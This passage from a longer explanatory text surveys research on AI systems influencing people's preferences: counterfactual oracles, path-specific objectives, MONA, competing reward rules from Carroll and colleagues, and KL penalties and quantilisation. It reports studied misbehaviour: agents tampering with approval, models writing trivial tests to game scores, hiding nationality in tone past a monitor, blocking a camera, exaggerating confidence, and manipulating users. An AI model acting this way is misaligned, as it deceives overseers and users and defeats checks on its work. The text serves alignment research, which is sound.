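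The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from a person. The agents tampered with the record of that approval, as the shop manager did with his comment cards. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Some limit on tampering is necessary, because no method can learn from ratings that an agent can distort arbitrarily, for example by replacing them all with a constant. But Uesato and colleagues admit that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings in particular.

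Changes in taste are often of this kind. A user who has learned to enjoy flattery rates it higher but may not rate anything else higher. In the example, let flattery add 5 only when the assistant asks about flattery, and let $p$ be the share of the time that it flatters. Helping now gets 1 on average and flattery gets $5p$, so training favours flattery once $p$ exceeds 0.2. An assistant learns to flatter less if it starts below that level and more if it starts above it. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that the method might still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions. But the calculation assumes that the effect ends with the next rating. If a user's taste for flattery lasts, each flattering reply also affects later ratings, and even an assistant that seldom flatters could cross the threshold.

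The method also needs accurate approval. The supervisor has to foresee an action's consequences, which is harder for actions the agent did not take, because nobody sees what they would have led to.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, could gain from making self-fulfilling predictions if it is rewarded for accuracy. For example, it could tell investors that a company will fail, so that they sell and help cause the failure. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents an oracle design based on the fact that an agent cannot influence people with an answer they never see.

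A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when an "erasure" occurs, an event that happens at random with a small probability. The system then hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. If $F$ is the quantity to predict, $o$ the answer, and $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

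$$R=-I_E\,(F-o)^2.$$

The oracle's best answer is $\mathbb E(F\mid E)$, the average outcome when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world where people do.

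Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. If people read that prediction, the company earns $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$. A model retrained on the published predictions would settle at 10.5, the only prediction that would match the resulting profit. The oracle's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but stayed above zero on the published ones.

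Whether that remaining error matters depends on the question. It gives the wrong number to someone who wants to know next year's profit, but someone who asks about a coming danger wants to know what will happen without a warning, so that people can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about forecasts of risk, which ought to turn out false once people have read them.

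The oracle learns only from erased answers, so collecting training data is slow. Suppose a company asks 100 questions a day and erases 1% of the answers. It gets one scored answer a day, so collecting 1,000 takes 1,000 days and 100,000 questions. Erasing 10% cuts this to 100 days, but staff lose ten answers every day. Scores also arrive late if the questions are about future events, such as a share price in three months. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the agent plans with. Staff then lose no answers, but the result depends on how well the model predicts a world in which nobody reads the answer.

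Real erasures have an advantage over path-specific objectives because some answers actually go unread, so the designer does not have to guess what an unobserved world would be like. Since the erasures are random, they also contain no information about the people the oracle might influence. Armstrong and Gorman recommend counterfactuals based on random future events for this reason, to avoid the problem of mutual information.

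But customers cannot rate an answer that was erased before they saw it, so the design suits only questions that the company can check against something other than the user's response. For example, the company could ask whether the insurer will accept a warranty claim, provided that the customer files the claim whether or not they get an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the similar example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is erased.

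Oracles can also undermine one another. If one oracle's answer is erased and the user puts the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* extended this to rival organisations that each build an oracle, perhaps to predict the stock market. Unless they all erase their answers at the same moments, each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. The post itself points out that an oracle might foresee a hostile group taking over its scoring system, and give answers that please that group. Another commenter objected that a capable enough system might find a way to affect the physical computer that does the scoring.

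### Language models

Direct tests of path-specific objectives on language models are hard to find. The closest recent work is *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Like the method of Uesato and colleagues, this training method combines short-sighted optimisation with an overseer's approval of each step. The paper applies the graphical test for control incentives and proves that, at each step, the agent has such an incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive over all of them. If each conversation counts as one step, an assistant trained this way would gain nothing by making a user easier to please in later conversations, but it would still gain by winning undeserved approval in the current one.

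Decoupling would do less for a chatbot than for an agent that pushes blocks. A person has to read a reply to judge it, and a persuasive reply will influence that judgement even if the assistant never sent it to the user. Decoupling can still protect the judgement from the effects of earlier conversations, and ordinary RLHF with paid raters already does this to some extent. If the raters are not the users, a model gets no extra reward for changing users' tastes over several months. A company that trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings loses this protection.

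These methods also would not have prevented most of the failures seen in language models so far. For example, users already liked the needless farewells of Meta's chatbot, so scoring it as if their tastes had never changed would still have rewarded those farewells.

A model may also manipulate people without being instructed to. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in long conversations, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 goals such as steering the user towards a particular option, prolonging the dialogue or making the user more dependent. These goals changed the model's tactics considerably, and when it had to push the user towards an outcome, it tended to choose emotional tactics that weakened the user's resistance. But the benchmark also recorded some manipulation without any such goal. Because the goals were set in the prompt and not through training, the results do not show how a model would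 behave after training on a path-specific objective. They do suggest that a model could keep its existing manipulative habits even if a developer removed the reward for influencing users.

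## Deciding whose judgement counts when people change

A designer can score an agent by the preferences people had before the agent changed them, but must then justify that choice. The music teacher's pupil rates an hour of scales poorly in January and highly in December. If an AI tutor could bring about the same change, its designer would need a rule for whether the January pupil, the December pupil or some other version of the pupil should judge the tutor.

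The choice matters only when these versions disagree. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. In their example, a system can turn Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist. This is ambiguous because Bob in his natural state would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them, while the influenced Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped liking them.

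### Eight candidate rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give an agent in such situations:

| Objective | How it scores the agent | Why a designer might choose it | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person evaluates each step as they are at that step | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | The system converts Bob, who is pleased afterwards |
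| Final reward | The person at the end evaluates every step | People often judge better in hindsight | The system converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start evaluates every step | Changing the judge should bring no advantage | A Bob who starts out converted stays converted |
| Natural-shifts reward | At each step, the evaluation comes from the person as they would have been by then under inaction | People can develop, but the agent gains nothing by replacing the judge | The agent may still push a man into a life he hates |
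| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave people's cognitive states to develop as they would under inaction | The constraint rules out influence | It rules out good teaching too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person evaluates the current step, and nothing later counts | The agent cannot profit from later changes | Clickbait still pays |
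| Privileged reward | One chosen cognitive state evaluates every step | Some states of mind are better placed to judge | Somebody has to choose the state |
| ParetoUD | The policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reachable state's standards, with no better compromise available | No version of the person has grounds for complaint | Often only inaction qualifies |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. Training a recommender on clicks resembles real-time reward. A star rating at the end of a conversation is closer to final reward, because the customer judges the whole conversation after the assistant has had a chance to change their mind. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a chatbot on them over long simulated conversations is using initial reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

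Final reward gives an agent the most freedom to influence the person. If there is just one step and the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the converted Bob scores that step at 100, whereas the natural Bob would score it at 10 if the system did nothing. Under real-time reward, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing only when there are at least three steps, because the natural Bob's objection still counts once.

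Real-time reward has a less obvious fault, which is that it can favour influencing a person who would prefer inaction both before and after being influenced. Suppose a person in their ordinary state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the influenced state scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In either state they prefer inaction by 5 points. Over two steps, inaction earns $5+5=10$, while influence followed by inaction earns $0+25=25$, so an agent maximizing real-time reward influences them. Carroll and colleagues would instead respect the person's own preference for inaction, since it holds in both states.

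Privileged reward has the longest history. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging actions as a fully informed and impartial "ideal observer" would. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A designer cannot consult either kind of judge, so an agent built this way would rely on someone's estimate of what the judge would say.

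ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and the last two letters stand for "unambiguous desirability". Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total that policy $\pi$ is expected to earn when cognitive state $\theta$ evaluates every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy beats for one cognitive state without doing worse for another. The rule never adds one self's scores to another's, so their scales need not match. It works well in the example of Taylor, who cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor all think staying undecided is worst, so the agent may encourage either career. In Bob's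 case, the natural self scores every conspiracy theory 110 points lower than inaction, so only inaction passes. When only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

### Freezing preferences

Scoring an AI agent by the preferences people had on the first day (initial reward) looks like the simplest protection. Hibbard reasoned in 2014 that an agent will lie to people or manipulate them only if doing so increases its utility. If those initial preferences define its utility, the agent seems to gain nothing by changing people.

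The technique comes from work on agents that might alter their own reward functions. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed programs that could rewrite any of their own code, including the reward function, and had them evaluate imagined futures by the reward function they had at the time of planning. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Let $\Theta_t$ be the agent's reward function at step $t$, $S_t$ the state of the world and $m$ the last step. At step $k$ an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums, and Schmidhuber's agent maximises the second:

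$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Installing an easier reward function for tomorrow raises the first sum but not the second.

People may still replace the reward function later, and the agent's behaviour depends on whether it plans for that. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area but starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the fault. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the value of rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent makes both valuable and collects both. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user so it can keep gathering rocks. An agent that uses its current reward function but plans as though it would never change has no reason to avoid the user or touch the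 switches, and ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the last two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies a related idea to a different problem. It defines an agent's utility in terms of objects in the agent's learned model of the world, so that covering a camera with a picture of a diamond does not count as having a diamond. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent should evaluate the future with its current version of that model. Both proposals hold part of the agent fixed, rather than a person's preferences.

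When designers fix a person's preferences, the agent can keep the person as they were, a danger called lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he happened to stop believing them, the system would convert him back. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. An agent that expected the retraining would also have a reason to keep him converted, just as the agent in the grid avoided the user.

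Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case in a cooking game that a person and a robot play together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The player cares about the team's score but also enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them enjoy it more. At first they enjoy only carrying plates. Delivering one onion would make them like both jobs equally, and they might then carry fewer plates. A robot that maximises initial reward would therefore block the player from delivering a first onion, even when that onion would raise the team's score. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until the player took up onions, because each soup offers three onions to enjoy delivering and only one plate.

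### The reluctant poet

Freezing preferences can also lead an agent to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, has a great ambition to be a poet, his only one, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, and he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

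Derek's initial preferences favour the assistant making him a poet and keeping him one. His later self scores that life at −10 per step, so his total, with each step scored by his preferences at the time, falls without limit as the horizon grows. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of serving his original ambition.

The assistant may not be wrong to start encouraging Derek. He knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, like people who train for years to climb a dangerous mountain. On what Parfit called the present-aim theory, it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to later ones. The stronger complaint is that the assistant keeps encouraging him after he has tried that life and asked to leave it.

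In another of the paper's examples, the agent changes the person's mind on purpose. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The agent can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he first wanted, and his initial self scores the result at 0 instead of −1. The frightened Charlie scores it at −5 because he is anxious and still short of his new target.

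Charlie's case shows why a method designed for an agent's own reward function does not transfer neatly to people. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A person's aims are not private, because they also affect the world through what the person does. An agent that wants Charlie to drink more can therefore achieve this by changing his aims, no matter which version of Charlie judges the result.

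Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with natural-shifts reward, but a path-specific objective would handle Charlie differently because it changes more than whose judgement counts. If the designer treats Charlie's aim as delicate, the agent is scored on the drinking he would have done with his original aim, so it gains nothing by frightening him.

ParetoUD does not protect Charlie either, since Carroll and colleagues list frightening him into aiming for three as a best policy under that rule. Every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one. Each version carries its own level of anxiety into both sides of the comparison, so the anxiety cancels out and doesn't count against the change. The model lets each self evaluate what happens, but it has no explicit way to record whether a self minds being turned into another.

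### Penalising the shift

Natural-shifts reward avoids some lock-in because its standard changes as the person would have changed without the agent. It still fails Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. It also fails on clickbait. Readers who got ordinary news would keep trusting the site, so the objective continues to score each piece of clickbait as a trusting reader would, long after real readers have become disillusioned.

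A developer can instead keep a score based on engagement and penalise the agent for moving people off course. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and three colleagues, tests this on simulated users. It requires a user model with two parts:

- A choice model describes how someone with given preferences picks among the items on offer. The paper assumes that users choose items they like more often, but not always, much as the standard reward model in RLHF assumes of raters.
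- A model of change predicts how preferences respond to what the user sees. The method learns this from users' histories, and because nobody observes preferences directly, it has to infer those too.

With both parts, the developer can estimate how a new recommender would shift its users' preferences before deploying it. The paper compares the estimated shift with two "safe" references, the preferences users started with and those they would have developed if the site had recommended items at random. Random recommendation serves as the inaction baseline. Training then penalises shifts that depart from these references.

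In the simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones did. The method's estimates correlated strongly with the simulated users' true preferences, and both gave the same ranking of the recommenders.

Developers can't observe real users' true preferences to compare them with a model's estimates. The paper proposes checking whether the model predicts behaviour to gain confidence in it, but two models can predict the same clicks while implying different preferences. Suppose a reader clicks 30% of crime stories, sees many of them for a month, and then clicks 50%. One model might explain the rise by a greater liking for crime stories, which would count as a shift. Another might explain it by a new habit of clicking whatever comes first, with no change in her tastes. The developer could drop the choice model and penalise changes in clicking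 directly, but then could not distinguish what people want from what they do.

The developer also has to choose the baseline, and even a random feed can change people's tastes. Social media researchers have used other baselines, such as a feed in date order or no platform at all, and whether a recommender counts as safe may depend on which one is used.

### The same numbers for a good change and a bad one

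All eight objectives use the possible states of the world and the person, the effects of each action, and the scores that each self gives. Carroll and colleagues argue that this information is not enough to determine which influence is legitimate.

Their argument rests on the personal trainer example mentioned earlier. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, even for times when she is tired. The example is mathematically identical to Bob's because the scores are the same and the actions change Diana in the same way they change Bob.

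The table shows the best policies for Bob, Diana and Derek if Bob starts in his natural state, Diana starts tired and Derek starts ambitious.

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward (three steps or more) | Show conspiracy theories | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Show conspiracy theories | Nudge | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage poetry |
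| Natural-shifts reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward, original self | Leave alone | Leave alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward, changed self | Show conspiracy theories | Nudge | Leave alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

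The odd entry for Derek under final reward presumably arises because he recovers his ambition once the encouragement stops. The agent makes him live as a poet, then stops encouraging him just in time for him to become ambitious again and look back on that life with approval.

Every row treats Bob and Diana the same way. Many people would protect Bob and nudge Diana, so they would find every row wrong about at least one of them. No other formula that uses only these materials could distinguish the two cases.

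Averaging the preferences of the original and changed selves does not settle whose judgement should count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people facing a choice that will change them should weigh the preferences of their different selves. Suppose the changed self gets weight $w$ and the original self $1-w$, and that their scores are comparable. Per step, inaction is worth $10(1-w)-100w$ and influence is worth $-100(1-w)+100w$, so influence scores higher when $w$ exceeds $11/31$, or about 35%. A designer who wants the agent to influence Diana but not Bob must set $w$ above this threshold for her and below it for him, but has no basis in the scores for doing so.

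The two descriptions leave out facts that a fuller model could include. Bob comes to believe false things and Diana does not, and she may have bought the trainer because she wanted nudges. Carroll and colleagues accept that the descriptions are incomplete, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and turn it into scores. Even with these facts in the model, somebody has to decide that false beliefs count against a change and that an earlier request counts in its favour. The verdict on Diana is also uncertain, since she may have good reason to want an evening on the couch.

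### Two hard cases for any criterion

Good tests of a criterion for legitimate influence are changes that can be bad even when the person is content with them, and changes that can be good even when the person resists them.

The first is the adaptive preference, which someone forms because their options are poor. Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum discussed the problem in relation to poverty and the position of women. Someone who has long gone without schooling, income or respect may stop wanting them, and her reported satisfaction then hides how badly off she is. Both thought an assessment of her life should consider what she is able to do and be, as well as whether she is content. The tenant whose landlord persuaded him to expect damp walls is a small example.

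The second is therapy. Suppose a man who is afraid to leave his house asks a therapist for help. Halfway through the treatment, he often wants to stop, but afterwards he goes out freely and is glad he continued.

### Asking the person before and after

Carroll and colleagues describe two tests from the literature on nudges, which are small changes to a choice that steer people without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. The therapy passes this test, but so do Bob's conversion and the tenant's lowered expectations. Pettigrew replies that an illegitimate nudge can itself cause people to approve of it, and proposes requiring that people judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD extends his test from single nudges to whole policies.

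Asking twice protects Bob and the tenant, as long as the first question comes before the influence begins. But a woman who gave up on schooling years ago may refuse a tutor she would later thank, and anyone applying the test would accept her refusal without questioning it.

Therapy passes if the man's judgement when he signed up counts, but not if any objection he makes while frightened is enough to rule it out. Pettigrew distinguishes what a person values at one time from their overall judgement, which gives some weight to what they value at other times. The person only has to approve in their overall judgement. A developer could imitate this by asking users about a course of lessons or treatment in advance, instead of treating each complaint during it as decisive.

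### What people want to want

A higher-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, wanted to be someone who eats well. That instruction gives the assistant a reason to treat a craving differently from a considered change of mind. The same idea could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, if Diana, when tired, wishes she were keener on exercise and Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can evaluate a change from one cognitive state to another, which would also let Charlie object to becoming anxious.

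This criterion works well for the man in therapy, because he wants to be less afraid. It works less well for adaptive preferences. A woman who grew up believing that ambition is improper may not want education and may be glad not to want it.

An agent could influence higher-order preferences too. Carroll and colleagues report an answer from the economist David George, who argued that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that people can still assess a change as long as the two levels don't change together. That may be true of advertising's effect on a shopper, but it is less reassuring when a chatbot talks with someone every day about the kind of person they want to be.

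### Covertness, intent and harm

Definitions of manipulation often refer to how the influence works. Three features recur in these definitions, and each is easier to apply to a human manipulator than to a trained system.

If manipulation is covert influence, a useful test is whether the influence would still work on someone who understood it. Therapy usually passes, since a therapist can explain the method without making it less effective. The landlord's influence depends on his tenants not knowing that old buildings can be dry. But a person can adapt to poverty without anyone hiding anything from them, and a system can openly show Bob its conspiracy theories.

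Intent alone is an unreliable test of whether influence is acceptable. It would wrongly rule out therapy, because therapists intend to change their patients, and wrongly allow a recommender trained on clicks to change its users as long as the change was a side effect. Developers can at least examine what training rewards, which is easier than deciding whether a program intends anything.

Harm looks more promising, because a designer can measure some harms without asking the person to evaluate them. Damp walls damage a tenant's lungs whether or not he complains. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which includes bodily health and education, extends this approach to a whole life. Under her list, the deprived person's situation is bad even if she is content, and the patient's new freedom of movement is a gain.

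Such a list is a privileged standard that somebody has chosen, and an agent that enforced it could become paternalistic. The list also gives little guidance on changes that don't affect health, education or freedom, such as many changes in taste. A developer can still use it as a limited check that stops an agent from earning credit for satisfied users whose health or finances are getting worse.

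### Endorsement on reflection

Another proposal is to ask whether people would approve of a change after learning how it came about and considering the alternatives. The tenant who visits a dry house of the same age will probably start complaining again, which suggests that he had lowered his standards without good reason. The man who has finished therapy can learn everything about the method and still be glad he changed. This test also allows for harmless adaptation. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming knows why her tastes changed and may not regret it.

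Bob is a difficult case for this criterion. Telling him that the system showed him conspiracy theories to increase his clicks may only convince him that the conspiracy is larger than he thought. People reflect using their current beliefs and standards, which in his case the influence has changed. Asking him in his natural state avoids this problem, but again relies on the judgement of his initial self, with all its limitations.

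An AI system that runs the reflection can also influence its result. If a chatbot explains the alternatives and then records whether the user endorses the change, the user's answer is another measured reaction, and it may depend on what the chatbot chose to explain. The answer would be better evidence if the user could consult independent information or another person.

### Obstructing legitimate change

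Most of these criteria concern changes that an agent causes. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that designers also have to consider changes that an agent prevents. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change, in individuals or in society.

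On this view, an agent can do wrong by preventing a person's preferences from changing. The robot that keeps a player from touching an onion does this, and so does a therapy chatbot that goes on supporting thoughts its user was about to question. Constrained real-time reward avoids this fault, but it still prevents an agent from helping people change faster or further than they would have on their own.

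Ammann's preliminary account of legitimacy centres on self-determination, which is roughly how far people direct the development of their own values. Therapy does well by this standard, since the man asked for the change and can stop. The account also suggests how an agent could address adaptive preferences without deciding what people ought to want. The agent could make sure that a woman who has never considered further schooling knows what is available and what it costs, and then leave the decision to her.

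Self-determination is a less helpful guide when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict. Alice told the assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and months later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. She is directing her own development both times. If the assistant refuses, it overrules what she wants now, but if it complies, her earlier instruction could not bind her. The assistant could try to tell whether she has reconsidered or is merely tempted, for example by asking her again the next morning, but its designer has to decide how long she must wait and which answer counts.

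## Limiting the optimiser and improving the feedback

Most developers train on the ratings and clicks that people give, even if some other version of those people would be a better judge. Developers can keep these reactions as the score and still weaken the agent's incentive to manipulate them by changing how many future reactions count toward the score, how hard training pushes for high scores, or what people know when they react.

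### How far ahead training looks

Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping the optimiser's horizon short, but YouTube explored longer horizons, partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A system trained over only five steps cannot learn a form of influence that takes ten. A short training horizon therefore prevents slow manipulation, but it also prevents an AI tutor from learning to teach a concept that takes ten lessons.

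It also gives the system more time to gain reward from influencing people. A system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist in one step, but this loses reward at first, and the system gains overall only from the third step.

Finally, a longer horizon can bring the later costs of influence into the score, as with clickbait. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site clicks half of its ordinary headlines and 80% of its clickbait. One piece of clickbait disillusions her, and from then on she clicks only 20% of whatever the site shows. If the site shows her one headline per visit, the expected clicks are:

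| Visits counted | Ordinary headlines only | Clickbait from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

A site that counts only the current visit shows clickbait. One that counts this visit and the next gets the most expected clicks, 1.3, by planning an ordinary headline now and clickbait next time. If it makes a new plan at every visit, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it.

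With these numbers, a horizon of two steps happens to avoid both the clickbait and Bob's conversion. But if readers took a month to become disillusioned, a horizon long enough to include the lost clicks would also make converting Bob worthwhile. A longer horizon also reveals only the costs that eventually reduce clicks, so the score wouldn't fall if readers became misinformed but stayed loyal.

Even an agent that cares about its reputation may not be honest. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) analyse an agent that reports high or low confidence before each task and earns a fee if the user delegates the task to it. They prove that, in a two-round game, an agent that gives enough weight to the present fee does best by exaggerating its confidence. Concern for the next round can restrain it, but honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every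 report, she would take a failure for an honest mistake, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, its reports eliminated 68% of what the user and agent could have gained from delegation. They prompted the model to play this role and did not train it on fees, so the result shows how it responds to the incentive but not what training would produce.

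### An overseer's foresight

*MONA* keeps the horizon short and gets its foresight from an overseer, who judges in advance how useful each action will be later. In state $s$, the agent chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards at later steps don't enter the formula. The agent can still learn a long plan, but training encourages each step only if it brings an immediate reward or looks useful to the overseer beforehand.

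The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which was scored on those tests. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole task. Ordinary training credited the tests with the score that the code later received, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA credited each step only with its own reward, which led to a lower measured reward but better code.

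This is like an assistant that lowers a customer's standards before asking for a rating, because in both cases the first step makes the later evaluation easier to pass.

In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in its tone. For example, it described identical finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

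The third setting was a simulated grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. An overseer's poor foresight can therefore lead a developer to lengthen the horizon towards the range where agents learn to block the camera.

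None of these overseers was a person the agent could charm. MONA still rewards the agent for winning undeserved approval at the current step, and the MONA paper acknowledges that the method cannot prevent flattery within a single reply. The agent could also lower the overseer's standards as a side effect, and later training would then exploit the lower standards.

The source of the approval also matters. In a further loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the decision-making model finish the task and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten application. The first model again learned to encode nationality, because the tone of its rewrite influenced the copy. A human overseer who finished the task could be influenced in the same way. The researchers therefore want approval to depend on whether an action seems useful in advance, not on its results.

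This caution makes it hard for an agent to learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. The paper gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 the researchers behind MONA thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. For an assistant scored by its users, MONA would remove the reward for driving away critics and for changing users' tastes, but not for exploiting blind spots within a single conversation.

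### Staying close to a reference model

Developers can also limit how far training moves an agent from a reference model, usually the model as it was before feedback training. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives reply $y$, and $r(y)$ the reply's predicted rating. The usual penalty in RLHF makes the objective

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

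The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the reference model.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, sets a firmer limit. A quantiliser ranks the replies that the reference model might give by predicted rating and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them, weighted by their reference probabilities. No reply can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(y)\ge0$ is the harm done by reply $y$, it follows that

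$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(y)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[c(y)].$$

This bound holds even if the developer can't measure the harm or doesn't know what it is.

As an example, suppose that every honest reply gets four stars and every manipulative one gets five. The table shows the share of manipulative replies under each method:

| Reference model | Pure maximiser | Quantiliser, $q=0.1$ | Penalty, $\beta=0.5$ | Penalty, $\beta=0.1$ |
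|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 45% | Over 99.9% |

In the first row, the quantiliser makes manipulation ten times as likely, as the bound allows. The weaker penalty gives almost no protection. A model that always manipulated would have a divergence of $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be about 0.7 stars, less than the one star it gains from manipulating. The quantiliser's limit would stay the same even if manipulation added a hundred stars.

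In the second row, the manipulative replies fill the whole top tenth, so the quantiliser never gives an honest one. Manipulation also rises from 10% to 45% under the stronger penalty. Both methods treat behaviour as safe if the reference model already does it often, so they cannot distinguish common manipulative behaviour from common helpful behaviour.

Reference models can have such habits. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to persuade a sceptical juror. Even before training in persuasion, the models invented about one claim per game. A developer could first train the reference model on carefully checked replies, but would need a way to recognise manipulation when checking them.

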